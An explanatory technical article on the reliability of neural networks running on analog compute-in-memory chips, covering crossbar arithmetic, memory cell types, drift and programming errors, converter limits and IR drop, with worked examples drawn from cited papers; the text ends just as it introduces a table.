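# The reliability of machine-learning models on analog compute-in-memory hardware

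## What does an analog compute-in-memory chip compute?

An analog compute-in-memory (CIM) chip multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights in the same memory that stores the weights. An ordinary processor has to move the weights from memory to a separate arithmetic unit. The analog chip stores each weight as a physical quantity in a memory cell, usually the cell's conductance, which measures how easily it passes current. Currents or charges from many cells add up on a shared wire, and the total represents a sum of products. Computing this way saves time and energy but gives inexact results, because no cell holds precisely the value it should and no circuit responds in perfect proportion to its input. The chip therefore runs a slightly different network from the one that was trained.

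### Where the work lies

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and passes it through a chain of layers to produce a label. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication, y = Wx, is a matrix-vector product, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

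Nearly all the arithmetic is in that product. *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* (Moureaux, Lopes Temporao and Abreu Araujo, 2026) simulates a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 128 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs, the largest of which gives the digit. Its two matrices hold 101,632 weights in total, so one image takes 101,632 multiplications and about as many additions, but only 138 evaluations of a nonlinear function.

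A language model's attention step multiplies two matrices that both change with every input, so a chip with slowly written cells gains little there. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of operations that use fixed weights at 95% in conventional image networks and 65% in a transformer (the usual language-model design) reading 512 tokens, and the transformer's share falls as the text gets longer. Designers generally use digital circuits beside the arrays to compute the attention products.

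Moving a model's weights can take more energy than computing with them. In a chip made with a 7-nanometre process, a 32-bit floating-point operation takes about 1.31 picojoules and a 64-bit read from external memory takes about 1,300, according to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026). That read fetches two 32-bit weights, so fetching a weight takes roughly 500 times as much energy as multiplying by it. Reading from SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, takes less energy, but fetching one 8-bit weight from SRAM outside the processor core still often takes over ten times the energy of a multiply-and-add, according to *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026).

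How much this matters depends on how often the processor reuses each weight it fetches. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) draws on older, 65-nanometre measurements, in which a read from external memory uses as much energy as about 200 multiply-and-add steps and a read from SRAM as much as about 6. If the processor uses each fetched weight for more steps than that, arithmetic takes more energy than fetching, as it does in convolutional networks of up to four or five layers. The case for CIM is strongest for large networks that answer one request at a time, because each fetched weight is then used for few inputs.

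### One array, step by step

The basic unit is the array, also called a crossbar or a tile, which is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing and converters at the edges. In the description below, the weights are already stored in the cells, inputs enter along the rows, and outputs leave along the columns. Some papers swap the rows and columns, which doesn't change the computation.

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns a digital input into a voltage. The input's value can set either the height of the voltage or the length of a fixed-height pulse. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that uses pulse length. The output is then the accumulated charge instead of the current at one instant.

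Each cell now passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. This is Ohm's law, and it does the multiplication. All the cells of a column feed one wire, where Kirchhoff's law takes over: the current leaving the wire equals the sum of the currents entering it. So for column j, with conductances G and row voltages V,

Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

which is one entry of a matrix-vector product. Every column does this at the same time. In Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, the comparison is between a single step for the array, whatever its size, and a digital workload that grows with the square of the matrix dimension. A 256 × 256 array makes the saving in traffic easy to see: 65,536 weights stay where they are, 256 numbers go in and 256 come out.

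An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns each column's current or charge back into a number. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's newest design, a flash-memory chip built with Micron, in which a counter records how many times the current fills a small capacitor. The count has no natural unit, so digital logic multiplies it by a scale factor and adds an offset to bring it back to the range the next layer expects. This step also corrects for converters that read a little high or low. On the 64-core chip, the same logic applies ReLU, rounds the result to 8 bits and sends it to the next core.

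Analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) can use more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself, a problem that Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) call the "ADC wall" in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Designers therefore limit ADC precision, which affects accuracy.

### Negative weights, and a worked example

A conductance cannot be negative, but about half of a network's weights usually are, so each weight is commonly stored in two cells on neighbouring columns, and the second column's output is subtracted from the first's. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019) map the largest weight in a layer, ignoring its sign, to the largest conductance that their cells can reliably hold, 25 microsiemens (µS), and scale every other weight in proportion. They store a positive weight in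 the first column's cell and a negative weight in the second's, and use a single strong pulse to set the unused cell close to zero.

Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1, so 25 µS represents 1. One output depends on two inputs, 0.2 and 0.1, with weights 0.5 and −0.25 respectively. The chip applies the inputs as 0.2 and 0.1 volts.

| Weight | Input | Positive cell | Negative cell | Current in positive column | Current in negative column |
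|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 V | 12.5 µS | 0 | 2.5 µA | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.1 V | 0 | 6.25 µS | 0 | 0.625 µA |

The difference between the columns is 2.5 − 0.625 = 1.875 microamperes. Dividing by 25 µS, the conductance that represents a weight of 1, gives 0.075. With ideal cells and converters, the array's result exactly matches the direct calculation, 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.075.

Inputs can also be negative, and handling them takes more hardware or more time. Narayanan and colleagues use two row lines and two column lines for each weight, so a single weight occupies four cells, two of them always at the lowest conductance. After a ReLU, no input is negative, so the second row line can be used for other weights. The 64-core chip can handle all the sign combinations in one pass, but for higher accuracy its makers ran every experiment in four passes, one for each combination, which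 takes about four times as long. Some designs avoid pairs of cells by storing each weight as a deviation from a common offset conductance and subtracting the offset's contribution from the output. An error in that offset can then affect many columns at once.

### Matrices larger than an array

The matrix of a real layer rarely fits on one array, so it is split into tiles. Each array multiplies its tile by the matching part of the input, and digital logic adds up the partial sums. In an extreme case, Moureaux and colleagues simulate an array of only 4 × 4, so the 784 × 128 matrix of the digit network needs 196 × 32 = 6,272 separate operations. With 256 × 256 arrays, it would need four, and each of the 128 outputs would be the sum of four partial sums.

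Each partial sum passes through its own ADC before the digital addition, so the chip rounds several intermediate numbers, whereas a digital processor would keep a running total at high precision (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). On the 64-core chip, every layer but the first and last of a 1.87-million-weight image network spans several cores, and links between the cores carry the partial sums.

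Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, can be computed the same way. Joshi and colleagues flatten each filter into a single column, and the array multiplies that column by the input at each position of the image. Because the same cells are used each time, any error in them recurs at every position.

### Kinds of cell

Phase-change memory (PCM) stores a value as the conductance of a tiny volume of material, which conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. A current pulse melts part of the material and leaves an amorphous region whose size determines the conductance. The conductance can be set almost continuously, though it drifts afterwards.

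In resistive memory (ReRAM, also called RRAM or memristor), a conducting filament forms and dissolves in an insulating layer, and the filament's width or composition sets the conductance. The chip in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* uses about 255 conductance levels between 2.55 and 650 µS.

Flash memory stores charge in a transistor, which changes how readily the transistor conducts. The technology is old and very dense. Narayanan and colleagues program each cell to one of 16 conductances and reach 4.8 million weights per square millimetre.

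The resistance of a magnetic cell depends on the direction of its magnetization. Magnetic cells withstand many rewrites, but most have only two states, with resistances that are close together. The four-state cell that Moureaux and colleagues model has resistances from 9,357 to 9,900 ohms, a spread of under 6%. Unlike the array above, theirs takes currents as inputs and adds up voltages along the rows.

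Electrochemical cells have a third terminal that drives ions into or out of a conducting channel. This raises or lowers the channel's conductance in fine, even steps, which makes the cells attractive for training.

Each SRAM cell stores one bit, and analog designs pair the cells with small capacitors and sum charges instead of currents. The stored bits are exact, but the capacitors vary in size. SRAM cells are also large and lose their contents without power, so chips that use them often have to reload weights, which brings back some of the data movement that computing in memory is meant to avoid. Chips with non-volatile cells, which hold their contents without power, more often keep each tile of the weight matrix in its own array.

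### Running a network and training one

Most analog CIM work concerns inference, which means running a network whose weights are already fixed. According to Ulmann and colleagues, this is because a system trains a model rarely but runs it for every query, and at scale inference can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train in software, write the weights into the cells while checking each one, and expect the chip to reproduce the software's answers.

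That expectation often fails. Two chips programmed with the same weights behave as two different networks, and Ulmann and colleagues conclude that a model needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the particular system that will run it. Joshi and colleagues instead aimed to prepare a network for many chips with one round of software training, during which they added random errors to the weights. Although this is called hardware-aware training, it happens entirely on ordinary computers.

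In on-chip training, the cells themselves change during learning. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for a widely used simulator, describes three stages. First, data passes forward through the arrays as in inference. Then the output error passes backward, entering each array through the columns and leaving through the rows. Finally, pulses raise or lower each cell's conductance in proportion to the product of its input and its error. For this last stage, a cell must do much more than hold a value. It must respond to small pulses with small, predictable changes, and it must survive a great many of them. According to the survey by Wolters and colleagues, ReRAM endures about 100,000 writes, PCM about ten million, and SRAM more than 10¹⁶.

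### A wrong matrix, or no matrix at all

If the first cell in the two-weight example ended up at 13.5 µS instead of 12.5 µS, the output would be 0.083 instead of 0.075. Doubling both inputs would double the output to 0.166. The cell behaves like a weight of 0.54, and the array still performs a matrix-vector product, but with a different matrix. Errors like this come from variability, meaning differences between cells, between repeated operations on one cell, and in one cell over time.

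If the cells are perfect but the ADC on the positive column cannot register more than 4 microamperes, the original inputs still give 0.075. Doubling the inputs sends 5 microamperes down that column, but the ADC reads only 4, so the output is 0.11 instead of 0.15. No pair of weights could give 0.075 for the original inputs and 0.11 for the doubled ones, because doubling the inputs would double the output. The error is therefore nonlinear, and correcting the weights cannot remove it.

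An ideal array computes Gv, the product of its conductance matrix G and the input voltages v. Mannocci and colleagues write the output of a real array as (G + δG)(v + δv) + δi, where the δ terms are errors in the conductances, input voltages and output currents. The result is often a slightly perturbed matrix product, but the errors may depend on the inputs, as they do when a converter saturates. Some errors stay fixed after the array is programmed and others change from moment to moment, so a correction measured once will not work for both.

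Le Gallo and colleagues separated the error caused by wrong weights from the other errors on their 64-core chip. They wrote a random matrix into each core, sent in 2,048 random inputs, and computed the matrix that best explained the measured outputs. The difference between that matrix and the intended one gives the error from wrong weights. The remaining error includes the effects of nonlinear converters, voltage lost along the wires, and random read noise, so the split doesn't exactly separate variability from nonlinearity. When one cell carried each weight, wrong weights caused most of the error. With two cells per weight, that part shrank and the remaining error became noticeable.

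In on-chip training, "nonlinearity" usually has a second meaning, which is that equal write pulses do not change a cell's conductance by equal amounts. This write nonlinearity is also separate from variability. In tests reported in *An Emerging NVM-Based On-Chip Training Architecture with Non-Ideality Mitigation* (2026), accuracy fell significantly as write nonlinearity grew, even with the variation between cells set to zero.

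## Why do the stored weights differ from the trained ones?

A trained weight is an exact number, but a memory cell stores it as a conductance that depends on the positions of atoms or charges in the material. Those positions vary slightly from one write to the next. For phase-change and resistive cells, Joshi and colleagues put the combined error at 1 to 10% of the target conductance, which is generally more than a network can tolerate if it was trained without accounting for that error.

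### Making, writing, storing and reading a cell

Cells differ from one another even before they are programmed. The oxide layer in a ReRAM cell varies in thickness (Diware, Gebregiorgis and colleagues, *Mapping-aware Biased Training for Accurate Memristor-based Neural Networks*, 2023), and the thin films in a magnetic cell are uneven. Xiao, Naik and colleagues made magnetic cells in five diameters and found that smaller cells varied more, so denser chips vary more (*Adapting magnetoresistive memory devices for accurate and on-chip-training-free in-memory computing*, 2024). These differences last for the life of the chip. Write-verify (reading a cell back and correcting it until it is close enough to the target) compensates for most of them in cells with a continuous range of conductances, because the controller sends an unusual cell more pulses.

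The same cell also responds differently to identical pulses. In PCM, each pulse melts and refreezes a slightly different volume. In ReRAM, pulses randomly create and remove oxygen vacancies, which are gaps in the oxide that let current through. In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) sent identical pulses to an array of 32 ReRAM cells. At the conductance where upward and downward pulses balance, the change in conductance from a single pulse had a standard deviation equal to 90% of the average change. Write-verify reduces the resulting error, but it stops once the reading falls inside an accepted range, and the reading is noisy. The remaining error is called the programming error.

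A memory cell's conductance keeps changing on its own after the write. The amorphous region of a PCM cell forms by sudden freezing, and its atoms keep settling into a more stable arrangement for years, which lowers the conductance, an effect called drift. In ReRAM, defects in the oxide move at random. The conductance shifts most in the first second after writing and then ever more slowly, a process called relaxation. Flash cells lose stored charge.

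Reading a cell also adds noise, because the cell's current fluctuates even when nothing else changes. In PCM, most of this fluctuation is slow. It is called 1/f noise because its power is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

A few cells do not respond to writing at all. In *Device Variation Effects on Neural Network Inference Accuracy*, Wang, Park and Lu (2022) distinguish cells stuck open, which carry no current, from shorted cells, which carry so much that they saturate the output of a whole column. A cell stuck open spoils only its own weight, but a maker has to replace a column that contains a shorted cell with a spare.

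A change in temperature affects every cell at once, though not equally. Amorphous phase-change material conducts better when warm, because its conductance is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is an activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, measured E = 0.29 electronvolts in a film about 5 nanometres thick. At that value, warming a chip from 25 to 35 °C raises the amorphous material's conductance by 44%. Their new cell has a slightly conductive carbon layer alongside the film to carry much of the current, which lowers E to about 0.10 electronvolts and the rise to 13%. Temperature has the largest effect on cells with a large amorphous region, which hold the small weights, so it changes the weights relative to one another as well as their overall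 size.

Drift also depends on temperature. *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory*, a 2025 study of cells between 5 and 400 kelvin, distinguishes three regimes, in which partial crystallization, structural relaxation (the settling of atoms described above) and random fluctuations control how the conductance changes.

### A model of a phase-change cell

The most complete published description of these errors is for PCM. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) presents a model fitted to measurements on a large array of cells in a 90-nanometre chip. IBM's open simulator includes this model, and much later work, including that of Karfakis and Gupta, relies on it. Its developers treated every random quantity as Gaussian (following a bell curve) because they prioritised speed over physical accuracy.

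Let x be the target conductance as a fraction of the largest one. Each write lands on the target plus a random programming error with standard deviation

σ_prog = 0.263 + 1.965x − 1.173x² microsiemens.

In the earlier two-weight example, where the largest conductance is 25 µS, the cell that held the weight 0.5 has a target of 12.5 µS. So x = 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.263 + 0.983 − 0.293 = 0.95 µS, or 7.6% of the target. About one write in three misses the target by more than that. A cell stuck open in the same place is wrong by the full 12.5 µS, thirteen times as much.

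The formula gives an error of 0.45 µS for a target of 2.5 µS and 1.06 µS for a target of 25 µS, which are 18% and 4% of the target. The absolute error matters more than the percentage because a column adds currents, so the higher conductance is worse despite its lower percentage error. Diware and colleagues make the same argument for ReRAM. They rank conductance levels by the error current each one contributes, so a level with a high percentage variation can still rank well if its conductance is low.

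Drift follows a power law. If a cell has conductance g₀ just after writing, then t seconds later it has

g(t) = g₀ × ((t + 20) / 20)^(−ν),

where 20 seconds is the time the model allows for programming and ν is the cell's drift exponent. Each cell draws its own ν from a bell curve whose mean and spread depend on the target conductance. For all targets above about a third of the maximum, the mean is 0.049 and the standard deviation 0.008. With ν = 0.049, the cell keeps 181^(−0.049) = 78% of its conductance after an hour, 66% after a day and 50% after a year. The fall is steep at first and then very slow, since each tenfold increase in time costs about the same fraction.

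Read noise grows with time as well, but much more slowly. Its standard deviation is

σ_read(t) = g × Q × √ln((t + T) / 2T), with Q = 0.0088 × x^(−0.65),

where g is the target conductance, T = 250 nanoseconds is the length of a reading, and the model caps Q at 0.2. The logarithm is a consequence of the 1/f spectrum. A longer wait lets in slower fluctuations, and every tenfold increase in waiting time adds the same amount of variance. For the 12.5 µS cell, Q is 0.0138, which gives 0.82 µS after an hour and 0.97 µS after a year.

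Summing many cells does not necessarily reduce the relative size of these errors. If a column has n cells with independent errors, the error of the sum grows as √n. But when the weights have random signs, the correct sum also grows only as √n, so the relative error stays the same. Rasch and colleagues simulated multiplying random matrices by random inputs and found a total error, including circuit errors, of about 15% of the size of the correct output. Rounding the inputs or weights to 4 bits would cause roughly the same error.

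### Why the average fall is easy to correct and the spread is not

If every cell lost the same fraction of its conductance, every output would shrink by that fraction, and one digital multiplication would correct it. The correction factor is 1/0.78, or 1.29, after an hour and 2.01 after a year. The multiplication also amplifies any noise the converters added. Chips can measure the factor by periodically running known test inputs.

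The table shows the conductance over time of three cells that all started at exactly 12.5 µS. One has the average exponent, and the other two have exponents one standard deviation above and below it.

| Drift exponent | After an hour | After an hour, rescaled | After a year | After a year, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | 10.1 µS | 13.0 µS | 7.0 µS | 14.0 µS |
| 0.049 | 9.7 µS | 12.5 µS | 6.2 µS | 12.5 µS |
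| 0.057 | 9.3 µS | 12.0 µS | 5.5 µS | 11.2 µS |

Rescaling puts the average cell back on target. The other two cells are off by about 4% after an hour and by 11 or 12% after a year, so in this model the variation in drift eventually causes more error than programming does. Further rescaling can't help, because the chip measures only the total current of a column and cannot apply a different factor to each cell. Removing this part of the error requires rewriting the cells.

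Low conductances also drift faster, so the mean drift exponent varies more than the table suggests. At a tenth of the maximum conductance, the exponent has a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.023. A correction factor that exactly restores those cells after a day leaves cells at half the maximum about 10% too high. Most weights in a trained network are far smaller than the largest one, so a single factor for a whole array tends to suit the small weights and overcorrect the large ones.

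Better cells reduce both drift and read noise relative to the signal. In one version of Syed and colleagues' cell, the median drift exponent over 64 cells was 0.006, measured in the fully amorphous state, where drift is normally worst. By the formula above, such a cell would keep 92% of its conductance after a year. They also improved the ratio of signal to read noise fourfold over a conventional cell.

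### Which errors stay put

Wang and colleagues stress that a programming error, unlike noise, stays fixed while the network runs, so the same chip computes a different network after each write. They simulated 40 writes for each condition and regard the best quarter of the results as more representative than the average, since a manufacturer can rewrite a chip that performs poorly. Drift makes this remedy somewhat less effective, because a cell's drift exponent becomes apparent only with time, and a chip that does well on its first day may not do well a month later.

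Rasch and colleagues divide the errors in the same way. In their tests, they draw random values for the programming error, the drift exponent and the slow part of the read noise once and keep them fixed for all the test inputs. They redraw the fast part of the read noise at every matrix-vector product. For the 12.5 µS cell at full input, the fast part has a standard deviation of about 0.31 µS, a third of the programming error. A real chip has no sharp boundary between slow and fast noise, and slow noise that is constant for one batch of images will have changed by the next day.

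The distinction between fast noise and programming error matters because averaging reduces only errors that change between reads. Averaging four reads of an array halves the fast noise but leaves the programming error unchanged. Reusing an array within a network has a similar effect. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, uses each of its arrays about 500 times per image on average. The fast noise differs each time and can partly cancel in later layers, but a wrong weight shifts all 500 results in a consistent way.

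Engineers can measure fixed errors, but each measurement, and any correction based on it, applies to only one chip.

### Resistive memory

Right after programming, a good ReRAM cell is far more accurate than the PCM model. Falcone and colleagues programmed their 32 cells to levels between about 10 and 90 µS and accepted a reading only if it was within 0.2% of the target. The standard deviation was initially below 0.1 µS at every level. Ten minutes later it was 0.6 µS, so most of the initial precision was lost. After an hour, the average conductance had also fallen by about 0.7 µS.

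Neither change depended much on the conductance level, so the relative error is larger for low targets. A spread of 0.6 µS is 6% of a 10 µS target but only 0.7% of a 90 µS one. Read noise in similar cells is between 0.2 and 2% of the target. Heat seems to do little harm, since a similar stack drifted by less than 4% over 72 hours at 85 °C. The longest measurement lasted a week and was made only at 50 µS, and the paper's ten-year figures are straight-line extrapolations on a logarithmic time axis.

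Thirty-two cells are a small sample, and larger arrays have shown more variation. *HARP* (2026), which proposes a way to write ReRAM more accurately, takes its error settings from measured chips whose programming variation is 5 to 10% of the largest conductance, roughly ten times the spread that Falcone and colleagues saw after ten minutes. The shape of the distribution may matter too. According to *Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026), earlier work modelled resistance variation as log-normal, a lopsided distribution with a long tail, and a bell curve fitted to the same cells would underestimate how often large errors occur.

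Karfakis and Gupta simulated both PCM and ReRAM using the weights of ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Their PCM figures include one rescaling factor per array. Their ReRAM figures use the cells that Falcone and colleagues measured, with a reference column that ages along with the weights. The paper reports precision in effective bits, which the table converts into a typical error as a share of the largest weight. The table gives this error averaged over the network's weights and at the conductance where it is largest.

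| Time since writing | PCM, average | PCM, worst conductance | ReRAM, average | ReRAM, worst conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 2.7% | 9.9% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 day | 3.0% | 13.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 days | 3.2% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

After the first hour, ReRAM and PCM have similar average errors but very different errors at their worst conductances. ReRAM's error is nearly the same at every level, while PCM's is concentrated at certain conductances, probably in large part because a single factor overcorrects the large weights. For a network that depends heavily on a few large weights, the difference between the two technologies would therefore be bigger than the averages suggest.

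### Flash

In flash designs that run their transistors at very low current, as in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, the output current depends exponentially on the stored charge. This gives fine control over a wide range of currents but magnifies the effect of small charge losses. At room temperature, a one-millivolt shift at the gate changes the current by up to 4%.

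Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, programmed 65-nanometre cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamperes and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days at room temperature. The currents rose as charge leaked away, whereas in PCM they fall. As in PCM, the error had an average part and a random part that differed from cell to cell. The average change followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a small adjustment of the read voltage largely cancels it, but the random part remains. Groups of cells with a larger average shift also had a larger spread.

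*Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists several problems in flash cells, including interference between neighbouring cells, sideways migration of trapped charge, and wear from repeated writing. Digital storage copes with all of these through error-correcting codes, which need a small number of well-separated levels and a separate reading of each cell. Much of flash makers' experience with unreliable cells does not carry over to analog arrays, because an analog array adds up the outputs of its cells before they can be checked individually.

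*Analog fast Fourier transforms for scalable and efficient signal processing* (2024) simulated speech recognition on SONOS cells, a type of flash that traps charge in an insulating layer. In the simulation, converters with more than 9 bits brought no further gain because errors in the cells had become the limit.

### Magnetic cells and SRAM

Magnetic cells come closest to having only fixed errors. Xiao and colleagues switched an array back and forth a million times and measured the conductances along the way. The average shift was below 0.6%, much smaller than the differences between cells, and no cell failed. After 1,000 hours at 150 °C, fewer than one bit in a million had flipped. The errors in such an array are therefore more or less permanent, so measuring them once is enough to account for them when choosing the weights.

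Even modest differences between magnetic cells can be serious because each cell's states lie so close together. Moureaux and colleagues modelled a four-state cell whose neighbouring resistances differ by only about 2%, so a manufacturing spread of 2% would be as large as the gap between states.

SRAM stores bits exactly, so it has no programming error or drift. The remaining error comes from mismatch between its capacitors, which is present from manufacture. Karfakis and Gupta leave this mismatch out of their SRAM simulations, which include only the rounding of weights, inputs and outputs.

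A rough calculation suggests why that can be reasonable. If 144 capacitors share a wire, one for each row of the simulated array, and they vary by 1%, the shared voltage is off by about 0.04% of its full range when half of them are charged (1% × 0.5 / √144). One step of a 6-bit converter is 1.6% of the range, about forty times larger. In such an array, the main source of error would be the converter rather than the stored weights.

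## Where does the array stop behaving linearly?

Even if every cell held the right conductance, the array would not return an exact weighted sum. Converters round and clip values, voltage drops along the wires, and some cells pass a current that is not proportional to the voltage across them. These errors change with the input, so writing the weights more accurately does not remove them.

### The equation used in simulation

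Rasch and colleagues simulate the analog part of a matrix-vector product with one equation for the output of column i:

yᵢ = σ_out ξᵢ + fᵢ( Dᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + σ_w ξᵢⱼ) xⱼ )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢ | analog output of column i, before the ADC rounds it |
| xⱼ | input on row j, which the DAC has scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and rounded |
| wᵢⱼ | weight actually stored, including programming error, drift and slow noise, in units where the largest conductance is 1 |
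| σ_w ξᵢⱼ | fast read noise of the cell: σ_w is its size, which depends on the weight, and ξᵢⱼ is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 |
| Dᵢ | error from IR drop, the voltage lost along the column wire |
| fᵢ | response of the column's ADC; for a perfectly straight response, fᵢ(z) = z |
| σ_out ξᵢ | noise that the circuits add at the output, with σ_out = 0.04 and ξᵢ another random number |

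The simulator draws new values of ξ for every product. The ADC then rounds and clips yᵢ, and digital logic computes βᵢ + αγᵢ × ADC(yᵢ), which the next layer receives. The DAC divides every input by α, the input scale of the whole array. γᵢ is the scale of column i, and βᵢ is the bias.

Outputs are measured in units where a maximum input on a maximum weight adds 1. When all inputs are zero, the weight noise and IR drop vanish, but the output noise stays the same size. Output noise therefore causes the largest relative error in small outputs.

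The equation has no term for cell current that varies nonlinearly with voltage, because the model's inputs are pulses of fixed voltage and variable length. It also omits the capacitor mismatch found in charge-based chips.

### Cells that depart from Ohm's law

In ReRAM, the current rises faster than the voltage. Lin, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors*, describe the current as a hyperbolic sine (sinh) of conductance times voltage, which is almost linear near zero and steepens away from it.

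Suppose a cell's current is proportional to sinh(V), with V in volts, and the inputs run from 0 to 1 volt. An input of 0.5 volts should give half the full current, but it gives 44%. If the inputs run only from 0 to 0.2 volts, an input of 0.1 volts gives 49.8%. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the voltage range, but a smaller range also reduces the currents without reducing the noise of the output circuits.

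If the weights are matched to the current at full voltage, the error is zero at both ends of the range and largest for inputs in the middle. *Deep Neural Network Optimized to Resistive Memory with Nonlinear Current-Voltage Characteristics* (2017) tested this by giving one layer of a digit classifier two sets of inputs with different distributions. With the same cells, one set produced nearly ideal outputs and the other produced large errors. A cell's error depends on its own input and, in the sinh model, on its conductance, but not on its neighbours.

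This nonlinearity is inevitable only if inputs vary the voltage, although Lin and colleagues call it inevitable in every array configuration. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) describes a ReRAM design that drives every row at about 0.8 volts and varies only the length of the pulse. Each cell then always operates at the same point on its current-voltage curve, so write-verify at that voltage accounts for the curvature when it sets the stored weight. This method is slower. In the design simulated by Luquin, Mackin and colleagues in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), a 7-bit input magnitude takes a pulse of up to 127 nanoseconds.

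Most arrays also have a transistor in series with each cell to stop current from leaking through unselected cells. The transistor takes a small share of the voltage, and the share grows with the cell's conductance. Since this share depends only on the cell's own conductance, the effect is a slightly wrong weight, which Luquin and colleagues call the "apparent weight", and the array stays linear.

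Some PCM cells conduct differently depending on the direction of the read current. Rasch and colleagues model this by giving each weight a second value for negative inputs that differs from the first by a random percentage, so the array multiplies positive and negative inputs by slightly different matrices. Adjusting the read voltage can correct the average difference but not the variation between cells. The error disappears in layers that follow a ReLU, because they never receive negative inputs, but transformers and recurrent networks have layers that do.

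### Voltage lost along the wires

An amplifier in the ADC holds the bottom of each column wire at a fixed voltage. The wire has a small resistance between each pair of neighbouring cells, and current from a cell at the far end crosses all of it. That current shifts the wire's voltage, so the voltage across the cells is lower than the intended read voltage and they pass less current. Each cell's contribution therefore depends on its own input and weight, its position, and the other active cells in the column.

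Rasch and colleagues approximate the fraction of its contribution that a cell loses as

c × (1 − (1 − j/n)²), with c ≈ a/2 and a = r × G_max × n × Σ|w||x|.

Here j is the cell's distance from the converter, n is the number of rows, r is the wire resistance from one cell to the next, and G_max is the largest conductance. The sum runs over the column and uses absolute values, because every active cell loads the wire. Their full formula for c adds small corrections, which the figures below include.

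The position term matters most when the weights are in an unfavorable order. With 512 rows, 0.35 ohms and 5 µS, suppose every input is at its maximum and the weights rise steadily from −1 beside the converter to +1 at the far end. The true sum is zero, but the positive weights are farther from the converter and lose more, so the output is about −9 on a scale that ends at −10. Trained weights are rarely sorted like this, and Rasch and colleagues treat a random order as the typical case.

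IR drop also changes during a single matrix-vector product. When inputs are encoded as pulse lengths, all the active rows start together and those with small inputs switch off first, so the current is highest at the beginning. Rasch and colleagues use the average current over the pulse to save computing time. They found this underestimates the error about fivefold when the weights are random and the inputs are partly correlated with them.

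Layout can reduce the array's nonlinearity. Luquin and colleagues simulate columns in which positive and negative products cancel on the wire, which lowers the current. According to *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023), designers often place separate positive and negative columns side by side, which also helps.

Cells can affect one another through the amplifier and stray capacitance as well as through the wires. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* reports measurements on a flash-type array of only 16 × 16 cells, where the amplifier could not hold the column voltage steady as the current rose. Neighbouring rows also interfered through stray capacitance. Switching on two rows together gave a lower result than the sum of the two rows measured separately. The gap was largest for physically adjacent rows and smallest when a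 row lay between them. These cells respond steeply to gate voltage, and the interference was often larger than the effect of the amplifier.

On some chips, the output also depends on the order of the inputs. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg, adds up charge from its rows over time. Kuhn, Klein and Fröning (2023), in *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations*, sent it the same pairs of inputs and weights in different orders and got different sums. A burst of large values saturates the input line before it can recover, and charge that arrives early has more time to leak away. They trained two software models of the chip, one with the order of the inputs and one without. The first predicted the chip's outputs with a mean squared error of 0.5, against 0.9 for the second.

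### How much does IR drop matter?

Karfakis and Gupta call IR drop negligible. They simulated 512 × 512 PCM arrays with a maximum conductance of 25 µS and the default wire resistance of IBM's simulator. In the worst layer they checked, the error from IR drop was about 4% of the typical output size. Including IR drop changed the accuracy of their adapted image transformer by less than 0.4 points, even at twice the wire resistance and with 4-, 6- or 8-bit ADCs. However, Luquin and colleagues conclude that IR drop is the most significant circuit error, using a detailed circuit model of a 512-row column in a 14-nanometre process.

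The table applies the formula above to random weights and inputs like those in Rasch and colleagues' standard test, where the average of |w||x| is about 0.1. The last column gives the share of the farthest cell's contribution that is lost. The highest conductance in the table, 650 µS, is the top of the range of the ReRAM receiver chip described earlier.

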